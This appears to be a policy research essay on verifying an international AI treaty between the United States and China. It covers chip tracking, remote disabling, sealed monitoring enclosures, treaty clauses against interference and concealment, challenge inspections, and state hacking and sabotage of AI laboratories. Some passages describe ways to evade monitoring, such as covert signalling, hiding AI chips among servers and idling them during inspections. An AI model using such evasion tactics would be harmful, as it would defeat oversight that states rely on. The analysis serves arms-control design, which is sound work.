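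Congress is close to a decision. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the act and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, and the act was not yet law.

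The act would help Washington find American chips in other countries but give Beijing no information about chips in American data centres, so it would not create an agreed sensor between the two countries. Another of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so China could lawfully have few of the newest tracked chips. China objected when senators moved to include the measures in July, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as an escalation in the technology rivalry. The tracking technology might still be useful for a later agreement, but Chinese officials will have first encountered it as a way to deny them chips.

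### Reporting and switching off

On-chip mechanisms can give another state information, such as a chip's location, or power over the data centre, if chips stop working when that state withdraws permission. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would come closer to the second kind by requiring licences to operate advanced chips. A chip would have to show a valid licence before it could connect, so the licensing authority could put chips out of use by refusing to renew their licences.

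Disabling is attractive for enforcement because it would force a violator to stop immediately. But if either side feared that the other could shut down its data centres in a crisis, it might remove the mechanism beforehand or build a secret reserve of chips without it. Hackers might also find a way to use the mechanism.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shared approval would make it harder for one government to abuse the power, but would not remove the risk of hacking. For a first agreement, it would probably be wiser to leave out remote disabling and respond to violations in other ways.

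Leaving shutdown out of the agreement's text would not be enough if the same firmware could both report on the chips and shut them down. An update might later add a shutdown instruction, so the monitored side would need to control or inspect updates. A simple optical tap is easier to accept in this respect because it receives a copy of the light and cannot stop the servers. Cankaya's design also puts filters directly on the links to remove hidden signals, and those filters could interrupt the traffic.

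### How could both sides trust the same device?

An AI chip has billions of transistors, so rivals would find it much harder to certify jointly than an Open Skies camera. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to minimize the complexity of the parts that both sides must trust, and to reduce their number.

Joint design is one approach. Arms-control researchers built a system called CIVET to analyse sensor readings from nuclear warheads. It ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and it showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly calls for openly published designs for the security features of AI chips. It also calls for a way to scan a finished chip and check it against the design, because a factory might depart from what the two sides had agreed.

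Open inspection works best for parts with no computing ability. An optical splitter can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Other optical parts let signals pass in only one direction. Cankaya would use such parts to control which computer receives which data. The parts would be easy to replace, so that either side could pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

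The sampling calculation applies to devices as well as records. If inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen splitters and find no fault, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are faulty. This assumes that the examination would reveal any fault, which is reasonable for a splitter made of glass but not for an advanced chip. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the devices after the inspection, so they would still need guards and cameras.

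The most promising approach for the complicated parts is to let each side supply its own. Cankaya's enclosure contains at least three computer systems: one the operator trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They use different hardware and software, receive the same data and release a verdict only if their results match. A single compromised system could block a verdict but could not produce a false one. The safeguard would fail if all three had the same weakness.

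None of the three sides needs to build its own powerful AI chips for this. A small, simple computer that one side trusts can send an untrusted chip the inputs for a calculation but not the answer the operator claimed. If the chip returns that answer, it has almost certainly done the calculation.

The operator must also be sure that the verifier's equipment is not being used to steal secrets. The operator would receive a copy of everything the verifier's taps sent out, and could recalculate the hashes to check that they contained nothing else. Because a device might hide a message in the timing or exact colour of its light, the operator's equipment would receive each signal and resend it with altered timing. The verifier would get a copy of the new signal to confirm that the content was the same.

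Some information could still leak. A computer in the enclosure could be rigged to give a wrong answer, and the missing verdict would convey one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate. The enclosure would need stricter shielding than the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's computers would handle model weights and customers' data, and even a few leaked bits might matter. But it would be easier to guard, because it might occupy only three racks.

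With its own taps and computers, a verifying state would no longer have to trust reports from its rival's chips. It would still depend on its rival for the building and probably the electricity. If the operator cut off a tap, the verifier would notice at once that the hashes had stopped, but could not tell from that alone whether the cause was a power failure or deliberate interference.

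## What would non-interference and non-concealment rules for AI say?

When a monitoring device in a data centre stops reporting, the two sides need a rule for deciding whether anyone has done something wrong. The fullest draft of such rules for AI is Article X of the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It borrows three promises from the 1972 ABM Treaty: to use national technical means in line with international law, not to interfere with those of other parties, and to avoid deliberate concealment.

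Unlike the 1972 text, the draft defines national technical means, as "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities", and is meant for many countries instead of two. It also leaves out the 1972 sentence that exempted current construction practices. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms-control treaties and found that all ten of its non-interference clauses and all seven of its bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. That count must leave out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to all states and forbids interference with national technical means. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, but it addresses some problems that the ABM Treaty did not.

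### How Article X fits into the draft

A promise not to hide things is easier to enforce once the parties have declared what they own. The draft therefore relies on its register of chips, and Article V adds a separate promise not to split up, conceal or reassign chips to keep them off the register. A technical body would collect the declarations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's reports against the agency's own inspections and outside information, including tips from other states. Krawec suggests similar confidential inventories for data centres, but thinks they are hard to achieve at present because no central body has the power to demand them.

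Article X would also protect people who report violations, such as employees, suppliers and officials. Their government could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and other parties would offer them and their families asylum. They could report to the technical body or directly to another party. An engineer at a Chinese data centre could tell the CIA about hidden chips, and China would violate the treaty if it punished the engineer. The 1972 agreements gave agents such as Tolkachev no such protection. The draft would not protect an engineer who sold model weights, since it covers only credible information, given in good faith, about violations or other extreme dangers.

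If the evidence points to a particular building, a party can request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, must approve the visit by consensus. The host must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from another party may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

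The United States and China would each also run a separate verification effort based on its own intelligence agencies. The technical body would pass everything it received to both countries, unfiltered. Neither country would then have to trust an international staff's judgement, but each would give its rival a complete list of its large AI sites. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that this need not prevent an agreement, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

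### Which sensors would the clause protect?

Satellites clearly count as national technical means. The American interpretation of the test ban treaty, set out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, also includes ships, aircraft and ground stations. An AI agreement should probably mention commercial satellites too, because private companies now supply much of the evidence about data centres.

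Devices inside a data centre are harder to classify. A power meter at a site in China would work only with China's permission. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to treat some monitoring of power, chips and cloud services as a sovereign capability, like a satellite. But the draft covers devices at declared sites in a different article, which does not expressly forbid tampering with them.

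The test ban treaty avoids this gap by forbidding interference with any part of its verification system, as well as with national technical means. This protects its monitoring stations even though the host countries own and operate them. The same wording in an AI agreement would protect a meter or network tap regardless of who owned it.

China has objected to the use of national technical means before. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), China and Pakistan opposed letting a state use evidence from its own sensors to demand an inspection. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that only a few countries controlled such sensors, which would put most others in "an extremely unequal position". The United States insisted on allowing this evidence, partly because its military and intelligence agencies might otherwise refuse to certify that the treaty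 was verifiable. The final text lets a state base its request on data from the international stations, national technical means or both. China accepted this, but Sha still listed it among the treaty's disappointments, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. Shared devices that both sides can read would meet part of China's objection.

### Does the clause permit hacking?

The word "cyber" in the draft's definition could allow a state to check its rival's compliance by breaking into a laboratory's network. Three points support this reading. The parties would have listed cyber capabilities beside satellites, a state can consent to something that would otherwise violate its sovereignty, and the drafters write that the agreement would not hamper existing intelligence gathering.

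The case against this reading is stronger, though not conclusive. The definition ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", which suggests that everything on the list observes from a distance, whereas an intruder in a network runs commands on someone else's machines. The drafters' notes on Article X describe national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, without mentioning cyber. "Cyber" could have a narrower meaning, such as scanning computers that anyone can reach over the internet.

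The reference to international law would not settle the question, because governments have accepted this wording before without agreeing on what it meant. In the test ban talks, the Russians understood it to exclude espionage, according to the Acronym Institute. States uneasy about national technical means had the phrase "respect for the sovereignty of States" added to it. The Americans thought the added phrase created no additional constraint, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

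A treaty can protect hacking as a means of monitoring, forbid it, or not mention it. If an AI agreement didn't mention hacking, just as the 1972 agreements didn't mention human spying, a laboratory could remove an intruder from its systems without violating the agreement. If the agreement protected hacking, a laboratory that repaired a security flaw might be interfering with a rival's monitoring.

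Article XII of the draft makes it more dangerous to protect hacking. As a last resort, it allows "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" against a suspected violator, and the parties promise not to treat such operations as provocative if they meet certain conditions. The attacker must publish an explanation, but can wait until it is safe. The treaty might then permit an intruder both to check compliance and to prepare sabotage, which would make the cybersecurity dilemma part of the agreement.

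### What would count as interference?

The Federation of American Scientists page gives destroying, blinding and jamming a sensor as examples of interference, all of which act on the sensor or its signal. Concealment hides the object the sensor is meant to detect, and a false declaration misstates the facts. The table applies these distinctions to AI.

| Act | Result under the wording borrowed from 1972 | What an AI agreement should add |
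|---|---|---|
| Jamming a satellite | Interference | Nothing |
| Reporting false electricity figures | A false declaration, since the sensors still work | A deadline for correcting errors |
| Feeding a false signal into an agreed power meter | Unclear, because the meter may not be a national technical means | Protection for all agreed devices |
| Copying the key of a chip that signs reports, or altering its firmware | Unclear for the same reason | A list of permitted repairs and updates |
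| Letting a power failure silence a network tap | Possibly unintended interference | Prompt notice and a time limit for repairs |
| Removing an intruder from a laboratory's network | Lawful, unless "cyber" protects the intruder | A statement that network security is not interference |

The ABM Treaty allowed the parties to discuss unintended interference in a commission. That may be enough for a handful of satellites, but a data centre with tens of thousands of monitored chips will have faults all the time, and an operator could hide tampering among those faults.

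Two of the draft's rules make it less important to prove what the operator intended. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an operator cannot explain a missing chip by saying that it failed. And if monitoring can no longer give sufficient assurance about declared chips, their owner has to switch them off, so a cheat would gain little by disabling a tap. But the technical body decides when assurance is insufficient, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. An honest operator would also need time to repair a fault before losing the use of its chips.

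### What would count as concealment?

Data centres deliberately encrypt their traffic to protect customers and trade secrets. This also prevents foreign intelligence agencies from reading signals that might reveal a forbidden training run, so ordinary encryption could be a violation under a literal reading of the draft.

The 1972 exemption for current practices would not solve this problem, because it covered building and maintenance work, not encryption. Negotiators could extend it to all current practices, but that would excuse any concealment already in use when they signed and make every later security improvement suspect. Current practices would also be hard to define. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures have changed little since 1997. The draft's first review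 conference would meet after three years.

SALT II allowed a side to encrypt missile telemetry unless this impeded verification. A similar test for AI works when the agreement gives the verifier another way to get the information. If network taps record what a declared site is doing, encrypting customers' traffic does not impede verification and is lawful, but scrambling the taps' data would be a breach. The test fails where there is no agreed channel, such as at an undeclared site. The United States would have to explain which signals it could otherwise have read, and China could reply that it never agreed to let anyone read them.

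The practices exemption works better for buildings. A data centre that already had indoor cooling could keep it, just as a shipyard could go on assembling submarines under a roof. New designs are harder to judge. A company that has always put its fans on the roof might build one site that sends its heat into a river through buried pipes, either to hide the site or to save money. The agreement could require notice of any cooling system that satellites cannot see, so the other side would not have to guess the company's motives.

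Trade secrecy would be more of a problem than it was in 1972. The draft's ban on concealment uses the same sentence as the ABM Treaty, which forbids more here because the draft limits more. A company can keep a training method secret without hiding a building from satellites. But the draft also restricts research into better training methods and chips, and the ban covers all its provisions. A rival could argue that a laboratory's secrecy impeded verification of the research limits.

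The test ban treaty expressly lets states protect sensitive places and information unrelated to the treaty. This would help a military headquarters with no AI chips, but it would be less useful to an AI laboratory because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. The two sides might therefore disagree about whether a secret was related to the treaty. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres out of military installations, where inspectors might learn other secrets.

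### A dispute over a weather centre

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and an American satellite finds an undeclared building in western China. The building's heat output and cooling equipment suggest that it uses about 15 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The owner says it is a weather-computing centre.

By giving that explanation, the owner might be admitting a violation, whatever the machines were calculating. The draft requires states to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and it gives "every supercomputer" as an example. But it leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that does not yet exist, so China could argue that the building contains 12,000 servers with ordinary processors, which the agreement does not cover. The two sides would then have to establish what was inside.

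The United States begins by notifying China, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. China has to acknowledge the query within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. This is still slow for AI, since in five days 10,000 H100s could do more than four times as much computing as the draft allows for a training run. Removing the chips unnoticed would be harder, because satellites might detect the trucks.

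The United States should probably ask privately. Open Nuclear Network (2024), in a report on enforcing the test ban, argues that building confidence in private is easier than resolving concerns in public. It also warns that formal requests for clarification create a public platform that states could misuse. The United States could support its question with a commercial thermal image, which would reveal nothing about its own satellites.

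China replies with purchase records, a floor plan and examples of its forecasts. These would make a lie riskier, but the forecasts could have come from another computer. Measurements from outside do not settle the matter either, because ordinary processors and AI chips both turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A weather model also calculates in steps, with processors exchanging results after each one, so its power use might resemble that of AI training. If China had hidden AI chips among real weather computers, a meter for the whole site would be even less useful. Scher and Thiergart warn that such readings are ineffective when the same data centre is doing other power-hungry work.

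A display like the opening of missile-shelter roofs under the INF Treaty would reveal less about a data center. China could switch off the machines while satellites recorded the building cooling, but this would not show which chips were inside.

In a short visit, inspectors could check a site's 12,000 servers for AI chips by opening 300 at random, without reading any data. According to the draft, current AI chips are easy to distinguish from other chips, partly by their large, fast memory. If inspectors found no AI chips, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 120 of the servers contained any. But 120 servers with eight AI chips each could hold 960 chips, enough to reach the draft's training limit in about twelve days.

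Power readings from individual servers would help inspectors find hidden AI chips. Eight H100s use 5,600 watts, while the average for this building is 1,250 watts per server, so the inspectors could open any server that used far more than its neighbours. The operator might leave the hidden chips idle during the visit, so the meters would have to stay for some weeks.

If China accepts these measurements, the dispute can probably end there. If the inspectors find only ordinary processors, the two governments still have to decide whether such sites belong on the register. If the inspectors find AI chips, China has broken its duty to declare them.

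If China refuses, the United States can request a challenge inspection, but China is one of the two council members that must approve it. The United States could also block an inspection of its own territory. Countries outside the council could not block inspections of theirs, so the right to inspect is weakest against the two countries whose cheating would matter most.

The test ban treaty requires 30 votes from a 51-member council to approve an inspection, so no country can block one alone. If the council had only two members, either the accused could block an inspection or the accuser could insist on one. The INF Treaty let the accuser insist, but only at listed sites and within a yearly quota. The draft has both a quota and a veto, and the veto makes the quota largely redundant between the United States and China. It would be better to drop the veto, keep the quota and make states pay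 for frivolous requests, as the test ban treaty allows.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. They note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. With an automatic trigger, the United States would not have to accuse China, although China could still refuse to let inspectors in. Experience with nuclear inspections gives some support for making such visits easier to start. According to Baker, the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under agreements that make it politically easier to do so, and its older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones.

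The draft is most dangerous after a refusal. Without China's vote, the council cannot find that China has broken the treaty. But under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that another is violating the treaty to develop superintelligence may take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes. Outside emergencies, it must first try steps such as sanctions, but it does not need the council's prior approval. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The threat is meant to deter cheating, and the short deadlines are meant to encourage states to wait for a ruling before they act. Even so, the United States could attack a weather centre on the evidence of a heat image, without anyone having looked inside.

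A milder consequence would be safer. The agreement could require the owner to switch off a disputed site until inspectors had visited, as the draft already requires for declared chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor. If the building normally released its heat into the open air, satellites could show whether it had gone cold. An honest weather service would have a strong reason to accept a short visit, because it would lose its forecasts until inspectors came. If China refused to switch the site off, it would clearly breach the agreement, and the United States could prove this without entering the building.

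### Listing what is allowed

The strongest objection to borrowing the 1972 wording is that a state could use it both to excuse intrusion and to object to ordinary security measures. An American agency could hack a Chinese laboratory, call this a national technical means, and accuse China of interference when the laboratory fixed the flaw the agency had used. China could call an American company's new encryption deliberate concealment. Both arguments are weak, but a council that acts only by consensus could not reject either.

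The vague wording of 1972 helped keep American satellites secret. Today companies sell satellite pictures, and governments have no shared understanding about hacking. Negotiators could therefore list the permitted channels and define the other terms by reference to them:

- **Protected sensors** are satellites, aircraft and receivers outside the other party's territory, and agreed devices that an annex lists by type and site.
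- **Interference** means damaging, blocking or bypassing a protected sensor, or feeding it false signals.
- **Concealment** means hiding a chip or site that the agreement requires a party to declare, or altering a declared site without notice so that protected sensors can no longer check it.
- **Ordinary security**, including encryption and the removal of intruders, is neither interference nor concealment as long as the agreed devices keep working.
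- **Hacking** into a network without permission is not a protected means of verification.

These rules would settle most of the cases in the table. Under the rule on hacking, states could not use the treaty as an excuse to hack, and laboratories would remain free to defend themselves, though the rule would not make states stop.

Lists have drawbacks too. A cheat can use them to learn which sensors to avoid, and new technology makes them outdated. The draft lets its technical body propose changes to definitions, but the United States or China could veto them. Naming particular satellites could also expose the rest, as Harris warned, but listing types of satellite would avoid that.

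The rules could list protected channels without limiting what may prompt a query. The IAEA already investigates sites after tips from national intelligence agencies. China would probably reject a query that openly relied on a stolen file. But if American hackers learned of a hidden data centre, the United States could point a satellite at it and base the query on the image.

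## Would agreed monitoring reduce covert access to AI laboratories?

An agreement could refuse to protect hacking as a way of checking compliance, and both sides might go on hacking anyway. The argument for expecting less hacking under agreed monitoring is that states break into rival laboratories partly to get warning of dangerous progress, and monitoring would give them some of that warning lawfully. They would then gain less from a break-in, so they should attempt fewer.

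Agreed monitoring may address only some of a state's reasons for seeking covert access to an AI laboratory. The state may also want to steal a model or the methods behind it, or to keep a way of sabotaging the work later, and agreed monitoring would not let it do either.

### What a break-in is worth

Suppose a government breaks into an AI laboratory if the combined value of the warning, the theft and the option to sabotage outweighs the drawbacks. The drawbacks include the agency's effort, the hacking techniques it would lose if the victim noticed, and the diplomatic damage. The numbers below are invented, and the drawbacks total 8 in every row. The table also assumes, generously, that monitoring supplies all the warning the government wants.

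| Government (illustrative) | Warning | Theft | Option to sabotage | Total without monitoring | Total with monitoring | Effect of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly afraid of surprise | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 5 | Prevents the break-in |
| Mainly trying to catch up | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 11 | None |
| Mainly preparing for a conflict | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 11 | None |
| Cautious | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | None, since it would not have broken in |

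Monitoring changes the decision only in the first row. It prevents a break-in when the cost lies between two totals:

theft + sabotage < cost < warning + theft + sabotage

The monitoring need not be perfect. In the first row, supplying a little more than half of the warning would be enough. But one break-in can serve all three aims, so a government that breaks in to steal a model will also read the training results.

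Nobody has published real values for these gains, but the wish to catch up appears strong. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six China-based AI companies of large-scale "distillation" of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company can do this as an ordinary customer, so the accusation is evidence of motive and not of break-ins. Distillation may even make break-ins less likely, since a company that can learn enough from a model's answers has less need to steal its weights.

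The people who decide whether to spy may also see few drawbacks to it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that intelligence officials "do not need much excuse to spy" on a rival's AI development, because spying is their job even when little is at stake. If so, few governments belong in the first row, and laboratory security becomes important because it makes a break-in harder whatever the aim.

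Security and monitoring work better together. If better security raised the cost from 8 to 12, it would stop only the first government in the table, but combining it with monitoring would stop all of them. Monitoring also makes good security safer, because a laboratory could keep spies out without leaving the rival uninformed.

### What a discovered break-in would mean

Today, a government whose hackers are caught in a rival's AI laboratory can say that it only wanted to know how far the rival has progressed. This might be true, since it has no lawful way to find out. A monitoring agreement would weaken this excuse, because a government that wanted only warning of its rival's progress could have used the agreed monitoring. The excuse would still be somewhat credible if the rival had disabled the monitoring devices or refused an inspection.

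Governments should therefore be more reluctant to break in, but victims may also react more strongly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival breaks in 100 times over several years, 60 times for warning, 30 to steal and 10 to prepare sabotage. The victim discovers ten of these break-ins and cannot tell from the traces what the intruder wanted, so each has a 10 percent chance of being preparation for sabotage.

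Now suppose that monitoring prevents 50 of the 60 break-ins for warning and none of the others. Of the remaining 50, the victim finds five. The chance that any one of them is preparation for sabotage has doubled:

10 ÷ 50 = 20 percent

If every discovered break-in causes some alarm, whatever its purpose, the victim is better off with five than with ten. But each discovery would be more likely to start a crisis under monitoring if the victim retaliates whenever it puts the chance of sabotage above 15 percent. It would let all ten break-ins pass without monitoring but retaliate against all five with it, and on average four of those five responses would be mistaken.

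The example assumes that the victim has no evidence except the general pattern of past break-ins. Evidence about the particular break-in would help. If a laboratory kept its progress reports, weights and training controls on separate systems, its logs might show that an intruder had reached only the reports.

The two governments could also agree on a ranking of intrusions by seriousness. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example that places spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings at the lowest level, and stealing weights one level higher, alongside covert attacks that degrade training. With an agreed ranking, spies would know how much the other side would tolerate, but a victim could apply it only if it knew how far the intruder had got.

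### How much can the watched side safely reveal?

Agreed monitoring may supply less warning than a government wants, contrary to the table's assumption. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that access proving a state's compliance can also expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. A workable agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

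Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state keeps the agreement if:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying. A cheat loses this reward if the other side detects the effort or if the effort succeeds, because success becomes known at once.

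With invented values of *p* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.44. If satellites and spies can detect cheating only 30 percent of the time, the watched state has to help. An agreement is possible if that state can safely allow detection to rise to 60 percent, but not if it can safely allow only 40 percent, even though both sides would be better off with one.

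Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct international inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both guarded him and hid weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. This use of agreed inspections for covert access made the Iraqis less willing to allow them, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

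A state may also want to hide how weak it is. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. The naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors. An AI developer might similarly resist monitoring to hide that its chips kept failing or that it was further behind than its rivals believed.

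How severe the problem is for AI depends on what the agreement monitors. In the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and the same systems serve both. Inspectors would therefore probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. This is a strong argument against inspecting models, but a weaker one against counting chips, which reveals less.

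Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because the information it collects can also harm the state being watched.

### The feedback loop

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this problem to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might examine the number of chips, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

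Daley expects these risks to set off a feedback loop:

1. The watched state fears leaks and restricts the data it provides.
2. The restricted data leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of leaks.

How much verification is enough depends on how much risk a government will accept, so experts cannot stop the loop by calculation alone. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements.

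Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from secrets. The watched state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Technical experts should test how much leaks when someone repeats a query or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley expects filtering to slow the loop but not stop it. A sealed enclosure that releases only a verdict on compliance would be a strict filter, although a rival could still combine its verdicts with satellite images and other intelligence.

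Filtering weakens the argument that monitoring reduces break-ins, because the less the channel reveals beyond compliance, the more reason a government has to look for the rest covertly. A verdict that China has trained nothing above the limit would reassure an American government that feared cheating, but that government still wouldn't know whether Chinese researchers were about to overtake their American rivals by other means.

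### Will the warning come in time?

A warning is of little use to a government if it comes too late to act on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both continue to add computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the follower could catch up by secretly resuming development. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after two years. These figures describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of real national capabilities.

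A government could wait up to 90 days for the next update to the chip register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That wait could take up a quarter of a 12-month window, but about half of a 5.74-month one. A spy inside the laboratory might report sooner. To remain a good substitute for covert access, agreed monitoring would have to become faster as computing power grew. This favours devices that report continuously.

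Faster monitoring may also be more expensive, and in Gan's model two countries cooperate only while the monitoring they need costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, they can cooperate for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. These figures are probably optimistic, because Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it may reveal.

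### Would the spies go elsewhere?

Even the treaty's drafters expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for dangerous AI work alongside the official monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats searching for secret projects as separate from monitoring declared organisations and chips.

Agreed monitoring could reduce covert access to laboratories. If agreed devices monitored the declared sites reliably, an intelligence agency that wanted warning could spend more of its effort looking for undeclared ones. It might target chip smugglers, electricity companies or government ministries instead of the leading developers. Those intrusions would also be hostile, but few would put a foreign agent within reach of model weights or a training run.

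### Progress that does not show in the chip count

Compute is an imperfect guide to progress, which Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, considers a serious weakness in any attempt to watch a rival. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models and required much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts, in many laboratories at once, and too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.

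It is hard to get warning of a rival's new training methods without also acquiring them. Counting a rival's chips gives warning without helping anyone copy them, but a document that explains a new training method also reveals how to use it. No laboratory would share such documents with a rival through an agreed channel, so the wish to know about new methods would remain a reason to break in.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race towards superintelligence, not only under the sabotage-based deterrence that Arnold criticised. Their reply also supports agreed monitoring, since being able to count its rival's chips makes a government better informed. But the government would still have an incentive to look for whatever the monitoring does not cover.

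Some of that information is already available without spying. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, which lets American researchers study them. For unreleased work, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI inspectors to examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory is creating dangerous new models. The paper calls the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspector.

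More simply, both sides could run agreed tests on each other's most capable models. The results would show what a model could do without revealing how its developers had built it. A laboratory could cheat by withholding its best model, so the tests would reassure a rival only if the chip records made a secret model unlikely.

### Transparency under threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a harsher way to obtain monitoring, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state deters the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The threat would give states leverage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" when deciding whether a project justified sabotage. Inspections could also protect ordinary AI services from attack by showing that those services were harmless.

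Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not rush to adopt verification without a strong cause. Fear of sabotage would be such a cause, so it might lead a government to accept monitoring that it would otherwise refuse.

However, the threat is credible only if the state can carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects and suggests collecting information on the projects' scientists. Because a serious cyberattack usually requires access well in advance, a state that used this threat to obtain inspections would have a reason to keep its covert access to the laboratory's networks afterwards. In the table's terms, the gain from warning would fall, but the option to sabotage would become more valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that verification could eventually "supplement" espionage and sabotage, which is a much weaker claim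 than saying it would replace them.

Better laboratory security would create a further problem for an agreement that relied on sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Each side could improve its security without weakening an agreement that did not rely on sabotage, but such an agreement would need other penalties for cheating, such as sanctions or the right to resume development.

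The approach would be safer if states threatened sabotage openly but did not place hackers in laboratories beforehand, though it is hard to see how they could prove they had not. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. A state with the same expectation might also break a promise to keep its hackers out.

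### Would monitoring data supply targets?

A list of a country's data centres can also be used to choose targets for an attack. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a similar concern shaped the nuclear deal with Iran. The deal allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspectors at those bases might have collected information that the United States could use in a later attack.

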